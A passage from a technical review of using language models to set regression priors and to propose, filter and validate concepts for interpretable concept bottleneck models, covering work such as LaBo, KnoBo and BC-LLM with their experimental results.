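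At 20 sales, Gemini's prior was 5.8 per cent better than the best zero-centred prior and 5.7 per cent better than its own anonymised prior, so the gain depended on the names. With Gemini's prior, the estimated coefficients were also about 25 per cent closer to those from the full dataset than with the best zero-centred prior.

Given the dates, Gemini can't have memorized these rows or any published analysis of them, but it could have memorized older sales, which the city also publishes. Larger houses cost more than smaller ones in both 2016 and 2026, and Gemini may have memorized such stable relationships from analyses of earlier years. That would be good enough for someone pricing houses in New York next year, but it would be little evidence of how Gemini would do in a market that works differently.

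### True descriptions on the wrong columns

Zou and Liu next tested whether Gemini's guesses followed the descriptions or the columns. They gave the New York columns neutral names and attached every description to the wrong column, so that the column with the house's age might have the description "living area". For each rearrangement they compared the new guesses with the original ones in two ways:

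D = (correlation when matched by description) − (correlation when matched by column).

In a pilot, the two correlations were 0.96 and 0.14, which gives D = 0.82. In the main test, D was positive in all 20 rearrangements. If positive and negative values were equally likely, the chance of this would be (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. In the case that Zou and Liu examined, the misplaced guesses also gave an error 10 per cent higher than the neutral prior N(0, 1) did.

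This result rules out the possibility that Gemini memorised a list of coefficients and assigns them to the columns in their usual order. Gemini could still have memorised effects attached to the descriptions, such as a large positive effect for living area. Zou and Liu therefore take the result as evidence that Gemini uses the descriptions, but not as evidence that it reasons about them.

Descriptions matter much less when the column names are clear. When Zou and Liu kept the real names on 28 problems and shuffled only the descriptions, the guesses hardly changed on 17 of them. But in a dataset on the energy efficiency of buildings, whose columns are called X1 to X8, the guesses followed the wrong descriptions, and the error rose to as much as 53 per cent above that of N(0, 1). Guesses for a hospital dataset with column names like LAB_017 would depend just as heavily on accurate descriptions.

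### Problems generated from formulas

For the last experiment, Zou and Liu generated new data from three textbook formulas for the pressure drop in a pipe, the speed at which a small particle sinks in a liquid, and a firm's costs. The prompt described the setting and the range of each variable but not the formula. Each problem also included irrelevant variables with a true coefficient of zero.

Gemini gave the right sign for every relevant variable and a mean of exactly zero for every irrelevant one. Its guesses correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 with the coefficients that the formulas imply, but their sizes were inaccurate. With 20 cases, its priors beat a strong zero-centred prior by 5.4 and 7.2 per cent on two of the problems and tied on the third, but this advantage had disappeared by 50 cases.

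The sinking particle example shows why the sizes of standardised coefficients are harder to get right than their signs. The signs follow from the formula alone, but the sizes also depend on how much each variable varies, so the formula has to be combined with the ranges in the prompt. The particle's speed is proportional to (density difference) × (diameter)² / (viscosity), so in logarithms the coefficients are 1, 2 and −1. If the three logarithms vary independently and equally, the standardised coefficients are 0.41, 0.82 and −0.41. If the logarithm of the diameter varies half as much as the others, they become 0.58, 0.58 and −0.58.

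Because Zou and Liu generated the data themselves, Gemini could not have memorised the rows or read an analysis of them. It could still have remembered the formulas, which are in many textbooks. The experiment therefore shows that Gemini can apply general knowledge to a new dataset, but not that it could work out a relationship nobody has written down. A hospital with a new kind of measurement can reasonably ask a language model for the direction of the measurement's effect, but should estimate the size from its own patients' data.

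## Proposing concepts from class names, expert vocabularies and literature

Unlike a table of laboratory values, a folder of chest X-rays has no column names to show a language model. Someone therefore has to write a list of concepts before anyone can build a concept bottleneck model from the images. Language models have written such lists from class names, specialists' lists of terms, and published documents.

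### Asking with the name of the class

The simplest request gives the model only the class name. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, Menon and Vondrick (2022) asked GPT-3 which visual features are useful for distinguishing a lemur in a photo. It returned seven descriptions: a long tail, large eyes, a furry body, clawed hands and feet, "four-limbed primate", "wet and hairless nose with curved nostrils", and a range of coat colours from black to red-brown.

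Most of these are correct, and the nose is a very good choice because a wet nose separates lemurs and their close relatives from monkeys and apes. The claws are mostly wrong, because nearly all lemurs have flat nails apart from a grooming claw on each foot.

CLIP, the vision-language model from the first section, then compared each photo with every description, in phrases of the form "lemur which has a long tail". The score of class c for image x was the average

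s(c, x) = (1/|D(c)|) · Σ φ(d, x),

where D(c) is the list of descriptions for the class and φ(d, x) is CLIP's score for description d. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the descriptions raised the accuracy of the strongest CLIP model from 73.0 per cent with class names alone to 76.2 per cent. On the photographs of 200 bird species, the gain was between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points, depending on the version of CLIP.

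GPT-3 made some mistakes because it was given only a word or two. For jackfruit, it included the fruit's taste and smell, which a photo can't show. For "Vespa", which in ImageNet means the Italian scooter, it described a wasp, the word's meaning in Italian. Changing the name to "Vespa scooter" solved the problem.

*Language in a Bottle* (2022) presents LaBo, which adds a selection step. A language model writes many candidates, and LaBo chooses a subset by submodular selection, which uses a score with diminishing returns. If "long tail" is already on the list, "a tail longer than the body" adds little to the score, while "large eyes" adds nearly its full value. The paper reports that LaBo was on average 1.5 per cent more accurate over 11 datasets than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the image vectors. The advantage was largest with few labelled images.

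In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to list, for each class, the features that matter most for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They sent each of these three requests twice and pooled the answers.

Asking for surroundings produces concepts that aren't part of the object. A later version of the prompt includes an example answer for the tench, a freshwater fish, that lists a net, a rod, bait and a pond. A fishing rod may well help a classifier recognise photos of tench, but it would not help with a tench in an aquarium. For the bird photographs, Oikarinen and colleagues asked only for important features.

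Prompting a language model with class names works well for lemurs and fish because people often describe them by how they look. Patients who will return within 30 days have no common appearance, so prompting with "patient who will return within 30 days" would produce a list of general risk factors. A hospital would then have to check which of these factors appear in its notes.

### Filtering the candidates

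Oikarinen and colleagues passed the pooled answers through a series of filters, which many later systems have copied.

They deleted every concept longer than 30 characters. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, this removed three of 177 candidates, including "legs with two toes pointing forward and two toes pointing backwar", which GPT-3 had not finished. The rule is crude, since on the lemur list it would delete the entry for the distinctive nose (42 characters) and keep the mistaken "clawed hands and feet" (21 characters).

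**Similarity to the class name.** A model that recognises a cat by the concept "cat" explains nothing, so concepts too similar to a class name were dropped. Two text encoders turned every concept and class name into vectors, and the cutoff was a combined cosine similarity above 0.85.

They removed near-duplicates by using the same encoders to drop any concept with a similarity above 0.9 to one already on the list. This takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n concepts, which is about 41 million for the 9,087 that GPT-3 proposed for ImageNet and about 500 billion for a million concepts. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), whose vocabulary is too large for this, compares each concept only with its 64 nearest neighbours.

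**Presence in the training images.** CLIP scored every training image against every concept, and the filter deleted any concept whose five highest scores averaged below a cutoff, which differed between datasets. This could remove concepts that photos can't show, such as the taste of jackfruit. But the filter doesn't check that the matching images belong to the right class. In a collection that includes bears, the five best matches for "clawed hands and feet" could all be photos of bears, and the concept would stay on the list as a description of lemurs.

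After these four steps, Oikarinen and colleagues trained the image network to imitate CLIP's scores for each remaining concept and removed the concepts it imitated poorly.

They then measured the effect of each filter on ImageNet by switching them off one at a time:

| Filters in use | Concepts left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 4,380 | 71.89% |
| All except length | 5,347 | 71.88% |
| All except similarity to class names | 4,671 | 71.93% |
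| All except near-duplicates | 6,515 | 70.90% |
| All except presence in images | 4,478 | 71.92% |
| All except the check on the network | 4,462 | 71.88% |

The near-duplicate filter had the largest effect, removing 2,135 concepts that the other filters would have kept. The presence filter removed only 98. Accuracy hardly changed, except in the run without the near-duplicate filter, where the larger list made the final layer harder to train. With no filters, the 9,087 concepts needed more memory than the researchers had.

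They had not expected the filters to improve accuracy, because the filters were meant to make the list shorter and more readable. But because accuracy stayed stable, this experiment cannot show whether the filters removed the right concepts. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that with enough concepts, even random scores can suffice for accurate predictions.

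Other researchers have adjusted the limits to suit their data. For chest X-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) allows concepts of up to 50 characters and uses a version of CLIP trained on medical images. It keeps a concept if its similarity to at least one training image is 0.2 or more.

### Current settings, and how far repeated runs agree

The method has changed little since 2023. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) keeps the 30-character limit but replaces GPT-3 with GPT-4. Shi and colleagues' pipeline, from June 2026, sends the same three requests, each twice, and uses the same limits of 30 characters, 0.85 and 0.9, but has no presence filter. On CIFAR-100, GPT-3.5 proposed an average of 26.4 concepts per class, of which 17.5 remained after filtering.

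Shi and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times on CIFAR-100 to see whether it gave the same list each time. For each pair of runs, they matched concepts one to one if their cosine similarity was above 0.75, and divided the number of matches by the number of distinct concepts across the two lists. This ratio, a version of the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. It averaged 0.48 across the pairs of runs.

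For two lists of 900 concepts each, 0.48 corresponds to about 584 matches, because 584/(900 + 900 − 584) = 0.48. About a third of each list has no counterpart in the other. Some of the difference is only wording, since two phrases with the same meaning can score below 0.75. A newer model than GPT-3.5 might also be more consistent. But agreement between runs would not prove that the concepts are true, because a language model can repeat the same mistake every time, as the earlier experiments on effect sizes showed.

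The choice of concepts matters a great deal to a model's accuracy when the list is short, but less when it is long. Shi and colleagues trained models on parts of their bird vocabulary, choosing either the concepts most strongly related to the class names or a random subset. With 50 concepts, the related ones gave an accuracy of 38.6 per cent and the random ones 10.9 per cent. With 200, the random ones did better, at 65.5 per cent compared with 60.2 per cent. Two long lists could therefore give similar accuracy while explaining the same prediction in different terms.

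Some systems ask for a fixed number of concepts, which can work against the filters. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) requires exactly 25 per class from GPT-4o-mini, each two or three words long. It ranks the candidates by similarity to the average image of that class and treats concepts as duplicates at a similarity of 0.80. This ranking is a closer check than checking whether any image in the collection matches. If ten rounds don't produce 25 acceptable concepts, up to five more run without the image ranking or the similarity limit. Classes that are hard to describe can therefore end up with less carefully checked concepts than easy ones.

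### Choosing from an expert vocabulary

Text filters cannot distinguish a real disease from an invented one with a convincing name. A hospital could exclude invented diseases by accepting only terms from an expert vocabulary, such as the disease ontology MONDO. The language model can choose terms directly from the vocabulary, or it can write freely while a program maps each answer to the nearest term. Mapping is riskier because a nearest term always exists, so the program can map an invented disease to a real but unrelated one.

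Mishra, Meena and colleagues (2026), in *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse*, used exact matching to filter a language model's proposals for extending an ontology from a text. Each example came with a list of permitted terms and part of the existing ontology. The model, Qwen2.5-14B, returned triples of a term, a relation and another term, such as [asthma, is-a, lung disease]. A program kept a triple only if at least one of its two terms exactly matched a term on the list or already in the ontology.

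That rule lets some invented terms through. Suppose the list contains asthma, pneumonia, lung disease, myocardial infarction and heart disease:

| Proposed triple | True? | One listed term is enough | Both terms must be listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| [asthma, is-a, lung disease] | yes | keep | keep |
| [an invented syndrome, is-a, lung disease] | no | keep | drop |
| [heart attack, is-a, heart disease] | yes | keep | drop |
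| [pneumonia, is-a, asthma] | no | keep | keep |
| [an invented syndrome, is-a, an invented disease] | no | drop | drop |

Requiring both terms to be listed would remove every invented term, but also "heart attack", because the list has only the formal name. Neither rule can remove the claim that pneumonia is a kind of asthma, because both diseases are real and the program checks the terms but not the relation between them.

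Mishra and colleagues' results include errors of this kind. After filtering, 93 per cent of the triples that assigned a term to a type were correct, as were 94 per cent of those that placed one type under another. The researchers did not run the system without the filter, so the filter's effect is unknown. On a separate task with no permitted list, the figures were 60 and 62 per cent, but that task was also harder in other ways.

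In the task without a list, the similarity between the system's ontology and the correct one was 0.54 when only exact matches counted and 0.74 when terms with the same meaning also counted.

The permitted relations can be as restrictive as the permitted terms. Mishra and colleagues allowed six relations, such as "is-a" and "part of", and the system found no others in either task. A hospital that wanted to know what causes readmission would get no answer from a system that cannot express "causes".

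A fixed list may also lack the terms a particular task needs. Shi and colleagues used a general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts to classify bird species, without training on the bird photographs. Their model was 36.3 per cent accurate, compared with 62.3 per cent for CLIP without concepts. They suspect that the vocabulary has too few words for the details that distinguish birds.

### Checking names against a database

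A database that records facts about terms, as well as the terms themselves, can also catch false relations between them. Biologists often find a group of genes that are active together and want to know what the group does. A language model can suggest a name such as "DNA repair", which is a candidate concept because it could describe a feature computed from the genes' activity. But the genes may not be involved in DNA repair, even if the process and all the genes are real.

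GeneAgent, a system built on a language model, suggests a name for the function a set of genes shares, then checks the suggestion against biological databases. If it names a set of ten genes "DNA repair" and the databases link only one of them to that function, that is a reason to revise the name. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,106 gene sets from several sources and found it consistently and significantly more accurate than GPT-4. They also applied it to seven new gene sets from a mouse melanoma, where checking is less decisive because the databases may not yet record what the genes do.

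### Drawing concepts from documents

Many useful concepts, such as what a diseased lung looks like on an X-ray, are in textbooks and articles instead of databases. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built a system called KnoBo that takes its concepts from such documents:

1. The names of the classes, such as "atelectasis", are the first search queries.
2. For each query, a search program retrieves the ten best-matching passages from a collection of documents.
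3. GPT-4 summarises the passages as yes-or-no questions about the image, and gives the supporting sentence for each question. The questions must not contain the name of the disease.
4. GPT-4 checks that each question differs from those already accepted, that an image can answer it, and that there are enough positive and negative examples to learn from.
5. The accepted questions become concepts and also the next search queries.

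KnoBo repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has about 200 concepts, then keeps the 150 that it can recognise most accurately. Using its own concepts as queries lets it retrieve documents that do not mention the original diseases.

One of its concepts for chest X-rays is "Is there lung collapse?", which came from the query "atelectasis". The supporting article describes doctors diagnosing atelectasis when they saw a collapsed lung. The source is sound, but atelectasis is the medical name for a collapse of lung tissue, so the concept nearly repeats the class name. The rule against disease names didn't exclude it because the concept doesn't use the word "atelectasis".

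KnoBo trains a small classifier on image vectors to recognise each concept. For X-rays, a language model produces the training labels from 2,000 radiology reports per concept. KnoBo also uses a language model to decide whether each concept should count for or against each disease, and training penalises weights that conflict with those decisions.

Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether medical knowledge would stop a model from relying on misleading patterns. They built ten confounded datasets, five of chest X-rays and five of skin lesions, in which the diagnosis went together with something irrelevant. In one, for example, the patients with one lung condition were all of one sex and those with another condition were all of the other sex. The test images reversed the pattern. They also used ten ordinary datasets, five of each kind. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

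| Method | X-ray, same pattern | X-ray, reversed | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, same pattern | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned image network | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

KnoBo lost much less accuracy than the others when the pattern reversed. LaBo selects its concepts using the training images of each dataset, so the misleading pattern can influence the selection. KnoBo instead uses one concept list for all X-rays and another for all skin images.

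The reversed tests had two equally common classes, so guessing would score 50 per cent. KnoBo's 58.8 per cent on X-rays is therefore modest. It scored below 50 on two of the five X-ray datasets, where the misleading factors were age and the patient's position during the X-ray. On ordinary skin images, it was 6 points less accurate than the fine-tuned network. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to weaker training data, because an AI model, not doctors, had written the descriptions of the skin images.

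### How much the documents contributed

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with four collections of documents and with no documents at all. They used PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, StatPearls, a collection of medical reference articles, medical textbooks and Wikipedia. The confounded columns below average the accuracies for the same and the reversed pattern:

| Source of concepts | X-ray, confounded | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, confounded | Skin, ordinary |
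|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without documents | 72.9 | 72.8 | 78.4 | 77.0 |
| Textbooks | 72.0 | 72.9 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
| Wikipedia | 72.8 | 72.7 | 77.6 | 77.9 |
| StatPearls | 73.4 | 72.0 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| PubMed | 74.3 | 73.1 | 78.3 | 78.1 |

The documents made little difference. On X-rays, only PubMed beat GPT-4 alone when both kinds of dataset counted equally, by 73.7 to 72.9 per cent. On skin images, all four sources beat GPT-4 alone, but the best, PubMed, did so by only 0.5 points. One of the ordinary skin datasets has just 20 test images, so one more correct answer there would raise the overall score by the same amount.

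KnoBo's robustness must therefore come mostly from other parts of the system. When Yang and colleagues replaced the trained concept classifiers with CLIP similarity scores, overall accuracy fell by 3.8 points on X-rays and 4.8 on skin images, several times the difference PubMed made. When they removed the stated directions for the weights, accuracy fell by 2 points on X-rays and hardly at all on skin images.

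Two medical students also rated 30 concepts from each list on a scale from 1 to 4. For X-rays, GPT-4's own concepts scored 3.83 for relevance to diagnosis, and those from PubMed scored 3.70. The scores for whether an X-ray could show the concept were 3.03 and 2.77. For skin images, the students rated PubMed's concepts slightly less relevant but easier to see. With two raters and so few concepts, these differences are too small to rank the sources, but there is no sign that using documents made the concepts more relevant.

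GPT-4 had probably already learned most of what the documents contain about common lung diseases. Retrieval may help more with diseases GPT-4 has learned less about, but these datasets didn't test that. Here, retrieval's clearest benefit is the supporting sentence, which a doctor can look up and judge.

### What each check tests

The checks in this section answer different questions, and a false concept can pass any of them:

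| Check | What it tests | How a false concept can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Text filters | Wording | It is short and distinctive |
| Presence in images | Resemblance to some training images | Images of something else match it |
| Expert vocabulary | Membership in a list | It connects real terms wrongly |
| Database | A recorded fact | The record is wrong or doesn't apply |
| Document | Support in a passage | The passage is wrong or out of context |

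The false claim from the first section, that asthma protects pneumonia patients, could pass nearly all of these checks. It is short, and both diseases are in any medical vocabulary. A search would also find sentences that seem to support it in papers that discuss the mistake, and a program that copies one of them can easily leave out the explanation that follows.

Checks against lists and literature also favour what people have already written about. KnoBo needs passages that describe a finding, and then enough examples of it to train a classifier, so it tends to lose rare findings at both stages. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that needing paired images and reports limits KnoBo's use for rare conditions.

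Class-name prompting has the same bias, because the language model learned from the same kind of writing. When Menon and Vondrick asked GPT-3 to describe a wedding, it usually put the groom in a tuxedo, and the classifier did poorly on photos of weddings from other cultures. Adding clothes such as the dashiki and the kimono to the description by hand improved the classifier's accuracy on those photos.

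A strict literature check would also reject genuine discoveries. For example, Barlier and Skrlj's model used the main noun in a Kickstarter project's title to assess the project, and there may be no article that recommends this. A missing source means only that nobody has published the idea or that the search missed it. A hospital could keep unsupported candidates on a separate list and require stronger evidence from its own patients before using them.

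## Accepting or rejecting concepts on held-out data

A hospital's own patient data can show whether a concept predicts readmission there, which expert vocabularies and published documents can't. The fullest attempt to use patient data this way is BC-LLM (Bayesian concept bottleneck models with LLM priors), which Feng and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025. BC-LLM has a language model suggest concepts, then tests each one on cases the model didn't use to suggest it.

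BC-LLM keeps a list of K concepts, with K between four and ten in the experiments. It goes through the list one position at a time, keeps or replaces the concept there, and saves the list after each decision. If "history of drug use" is on 76 per cent of the saved lists, BC-LLM gives it a 76 per cent probability of belonging in the model. For a new patient, BC-LLM averages the predictions from the saved lists.

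### Why the language model sees only half the data

To decide on a replacement, BC-LLM uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard tool for drawing samples from a posterior distribution. The rule calculates

r = [P(new list | data) / P(old list | data)] × [q(old) / q(new)],

where P(list | data) is the posterior probability of a list and q is the probability that the language model proposes a concept. If r is 1 or more, the new concept replaces the old one. Otherwise it does so with probability r. The second factor stops a concept from getting in merely because the language model suggests it often.

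Feng and colleagues consider two simple ways to get proposals. In the first, the language model is given the other concepts on the list but no data, so q is its prior. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability that the predictive model assigns to the observed outcomes. The priors cancel, so r is the ratio of the two likelihoods. BC-LLM can then use the data to reject any bad suggestion, but most suggestions will be bad, and the language model has to annotate every note for each one first. If one suggestion in 50 were useful, a hospital with 1,000 patients would need 50,000 annotations per useful concept.

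In the second, the language model sees all the data. If it weighed the data perfectly, it would propose each concept with its posterior probability. Everything in the formula would cancel, so r would always be 1 and BC-LLM would accept every proposal. But language models only approximate this reasoning, and the approximation breaks down on larger datasets. BC-LLM would accept all their mistakes, because no data would be left to test the proposals on.

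BC-LLM therefore shows the language model a random half of the cases. The posterior splits into two factors:

P(list | all data) ∝ P(outcomes in second half | first half, list) × P(list | first half).

If the language model proposes concepts in proportion to the last factor, that factor cancels with q, and r is the ratio of the likelihoods on the second half. BC-LLM draws a new random half of the data for every decision. Feng and colleagues advise against showing the language model much less or much more than half. Its suggestions become less relevant when it sees too little, and when it sees too much they become less varied and may fit only the cases it has seen.

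### One decision, step by step

Before the search starts, the language model reads every note and lists key phrases, such as "diabetes". It then writes the first K concepts from the phrases that best predict the outcome. Each decision after that has five steps:

1. BC-LLM drops one concept and picks half the patients at random.
2. It fits a regression to those patients, with the remaining concepts and the key phrases as inputs. The phrases with the largest weights contain information that the remaining concepts lack.
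3. The language model sees the top phrases and proposes about ten replacements, with a probability for each. From "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", it might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?" with a probability of 0.4.
4. The language model annotates every note for all ten candidates at once, usually with 1 or 0, and with a probability when the note is unclear.
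5. BC-LLM compares the candidates with the dropped concept on the other half of the patients.

The key phrases let a short prompt summarise hundreds of notes. The prompt also rules out some poor candidates, such as questions that join two unrelated concepts, that nearly always have the answer yes, or that would almost always have the same answer as a concept already on the list.

The comparison in the last step uses the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities assigned to each held-out patient's actual outcome. Suppose it is −210 with the old concept. A candidate that raises it to −206 is always accepted. One that lowers it by 2, to −212, is accepted with probability e⁻² = 0.135, and one that lowers it by 10 is accepted about once in 22,000 tries.

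Occasionally accepting a slightly worse concept keeps the search from stopping at the first decent list and records uncertainty about which concept is better. If these two concepts were the only options and equally likely to be proposed, the better one would be on 88 per cent of the lists and the worse one on 12 per cent. The rule becomes stricter as data accumulate. A concept that scores 0.01 worse per patient has a 13.5 per cent chance of being accepted with 200 held-out patients, but only about a 0.005 per cent chance with 1,000.

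With ten candidates, BC-LLM picks one at random, favouring those with a high held-out likelihood, and then decides whether to accept it. Suppose that three equally probable candidates change the log-likelihood by +1, −2 and −5. BC-LLM picks the first 95 per cent of the time and always accepts it. It picks the second 4.7 per cent of the time and accepts it in 77 per cent of those cases, so the second replaces the old concept 3.6 per cent of the time.

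Statistical samplers of this kind often run for thousands of rounds, which would take a lot of computation when each round requires annotating every note. Feng and colleagues made only five passes through the list, and the first was greedy, meaning it always took the best candidate. With four concepts and 1,000 patients, five passes involve 20 decisions, 20,000 queries to the language model and about 200 candidates. With that many candidates, the final score still has to come from patients who weren't used to choose the concepts.

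### What the convergence theorem promises

Feng and colleagues prove that, as the number of cases grows, BC-LLM's long-run distribution puts nearly all its probability on the best list of K concepts, even if the language model's proposals don't follow any consistent prior. The proof depends on several assumptions.

The theorem requires the cases to be independent draws from one population. Hospital data often don't meet this requirement, because the same patient can be admitted several times and treatment changes over the years. The theorem also applies only in the limit of unlimited cases and rounds, so it gives no guarantee for 1,000 patients and five passes.

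The proof also assumes that, whatever else is on the list, the best concept to add belongs to the ideal list and the language model proposes it with at least some fixed probability η. The chance of reaching the ideal list in one pass is then at least η^K, which is only 1 in 160,000 if η is 0.05 and K is 4. The key phrases should make the real chance much higher, but this worst-case bound guarantees little for a run of five passes.

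The requirement also excludes concepts that are valuable only together. Suppose the best pair is "drug use" and "missed appointments", but the vaguer "complex medical history" predicts better than either one when paired with any other concept. To reach the best pair, the search has to accept a worse list first, which becomes less likely with more data.

A simpler problem is that an acceptance rule cannot choose a concept that nobody proposes. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, describes an example. The team wanted to predict kidney injury after general surgery, and their first prompts asked only about characteristics of the patient. The language model never proposed the type of surgery, which often matters more, and the prediction model's AUC was 0.60. The AUC rose to 0.70 after the team added surgical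 factors to the prompts, along with a clinician's suggestions and a request for more specific concepts.

The theorem also assumes that one list is better than every other by a clear margin. Two versions of a smoking question may get the same answer for nearly every patient, and then even a large dataset may not separate them. BC-LLM then spreads its probability over both, which is reasonable, but it does not converge to one list.

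In the theorem, the best list is the one that gives the most accurate probabilities in a logistic regression using the language model's own annotations. If the language model regularly reads "denies alcohol use" as drinking, BC-LLM will evaluate the alcohol concept using those wrong answers. It could then reject a sound concept, or keep a badly measured one whose errors happen to predict the outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a concept is true of the disease, or whether changing it would change the outcome. The false claim that asthma protects pneumonia patients would meet the theorem's standard in a hospital that treats asthmatic patients aggressively.

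### How much the accept-or-reject step adds

Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, apply the same rule to complete written hypotheses, such as "the label is 1 if the digits add up to an even number". Another language model applies each hypothesis to the data. On the task where this hypothesis was correct, rejecting poor revisions raised accuracy by 22.2 percentage points over accepting them all. Without rejection, one bad revision can permanently replace a good hypothesis.

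They also point out that nobody can calculate r exactly for text, because it requires the total probability that a language model would generate a given idea, in any context, and commercial models don't provide enough information to compute this. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave out q and the prior and use only the likelihoods. BC-LLM asks the language model to state a probability for each candidate, but a stated probability of 0.4 may not match how often the model would propose that concept. Both methods are approximations, but BC-LLM's test is stricter, because Zhang and colleagues score a revision on the same batch of cases that the language model used to write it.

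### Rivals that learn from misclassified cases

The main alternative resembles boosting, in which each new part of a model corrects the errors of the earlier parts. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) looks for texts with similar concept scores that the current model predicts badly. For instance, a three-star and a five-star restaurant review may both praise the food and the atmosphere. Given both reviews, a language model can propose "menu variety", which separates them. The method keeps the new concept if it improves the model's score on 100 randomly chosen training cases by more than a set threshold, and repeats the procedure up to 30 times.

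This check is weaker than BC-LLM's, because the 100 cases that test the model also helped to fit it. Feng and colleagues also object that the language model receives only a few errors at a time and can't revise a concept it added earlier. The first of these objections is probably less serious with current models, which accept much longer prompts.

In *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) choose the examples more systematically. Their method, COAT, groups cases by the concepts found so far and shows the language model the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict. It then tests whether each new concept still carries information about the outcome once the others are known. A second question about smoking would usually fail this test because it adds little to the first. The concepts that pass form a Markov blanket, the smallest set that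 makes all the other concepts uninformative about the outcome. The blanket contains the outcome's direct causes, but also its direct effects and the other causes of those effects, so a concept can pass the test without being a cause.

Newer versions can also revise earlier choices. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten yes-or-no features and then rewrite the set up to 15 times. Before each rewrite, Claude received the current errors, how often each feature was present in each class, and how much accuracy fell when each feature was left out. A new set replaced the old one only if it did better in cross-validation.

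| Task | First set of features | After rewriting | Claude classifying directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotions in online comments | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

The average gain from rewriting was 2.9 percentage points, mostly from the first few accepted sets. News topics gained nothing, probably because their names already make clear what to look for. In the credit task, Claude on its own called 77 to 85 per cent of the applicants risky and did no better than chance, whereas a regression on its features did much better. The gains are uncertain because each test set had only about 100 cases. On the emotions task, the first accepted set raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points in cross-validation, but the final gain on the test cases was 6.3 points. Choosing sets by their validation scores probably explains part of the difference.

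### Bird species without their names

Feng and colleagues tested BC-LLM on photographs of 200 bird species. They grouped the species into families, which gave 37 tasks, such as telling different buntings apart. GPT-4o-mini proposed and annotated the concepts. The prompts didn't mention that the labels were bird species, so the model could not simply repeat known descriptions of each species.

| Method | Accuracy (interval) | AUC |
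|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 0.680 (0.614–0.747) | 0.874 |
| Image network with a retrained last layer | 0.664 (0.613–0.716) | 0.853 |
| Concepts annotated by people | 0.658 (0.591–0.725) | 0.835 |
| Concepts proposed once, from key phrases | 0.640 (0.573–0.707) | 0.810 |
| 370 concepts proposed without key phrases | 0.555 (0.488–0.623) | 0.759 |
| Boosting | 0.538 (0.463–0.614) | 0.722 |

BC-LLM had the highest accuracy, but its interval overlaps widely with those of the next three methods. All the methods ran on the same 37 tasks, so comparing them task by task could show a clearer difference. The results do show that key phrases are valuable, since a single round of proposals based on them beat a ready-made list of 370 concepts by 8.5 percentage points.

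How far BC-LLM leads boosting depends on the language model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, boosting reached 0.640 and BC-LLM 0.665, while a single round of proposals fell to 0.583. A stronger model may make better use of a few misclassified examples, which would reduce BC-LLM's advantage.

Feng and colleagues also showed each model a bird species that was missing from its training data. A good model should spread its probability over several species instead of confidently choosing one. BC-LLM did this better than the other concept models, though not as well as the image network. One image showed a dog wearing rainbow-coloured wings. When asked whether it showed vibrant feathers, the language model answered 0.5 and explained that the colours were vibrant but the wings had no feathers.

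### Recovering five known concepts

Nobody knows the correct list of concepts for a real outcome, so Feng and colleagues took real hospital notes and invented the outcome, using a formula with five concepts: whether the note mentions alcohol, smoking or recreational drugs, and whether it implies that the patient is unemployed or retired. They did not tell the language model what the outcome was. BC-LLM looked for six concepts in 100 to 800 notes, and the team tested the resulting models on 500 other notes.

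With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model that used the five true concepts. It also recovered more of those concepts than a single round of proposals or boosting did, and its lead in prediction grew with the number of notes. Even with 800 notes, its lists contained several versions of the smoking question.

The test favoured BC-LLM. The outcome really did follow a logistic regression on yes-or-no questions, and the notes included a section on social history, where most of the answers would be. The effects were also very large. The smallest coefficient in absolute value, 4, multiplies the odds of the outcome by 55, whereas chronic kidney disease, the strongest concept in the kidney injury model, multiplied them by about 3. The scoring was lenient too, since a concept counted as found if its annotations had a correlation above 0.5 with those of a true concept, although the researchers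 checked the matches by hand. The experiment shows that the search works when the true concepts are visible in the notes and have strong effects, but real causes of readmission rarely meet either condition.

### Readmission in heart failure

The last test used real outcomes. A hospital already had a model that predicted readmission for heart failure patients from laboratory results and nurses' charts. Its AUC was 0.60. Feng and colleagues gave BC-LLM that model's prediction as one input and let it add four concepts from the discharge summaries. They trained BC-LLM on 1,000 patients and tested it on 500 others.

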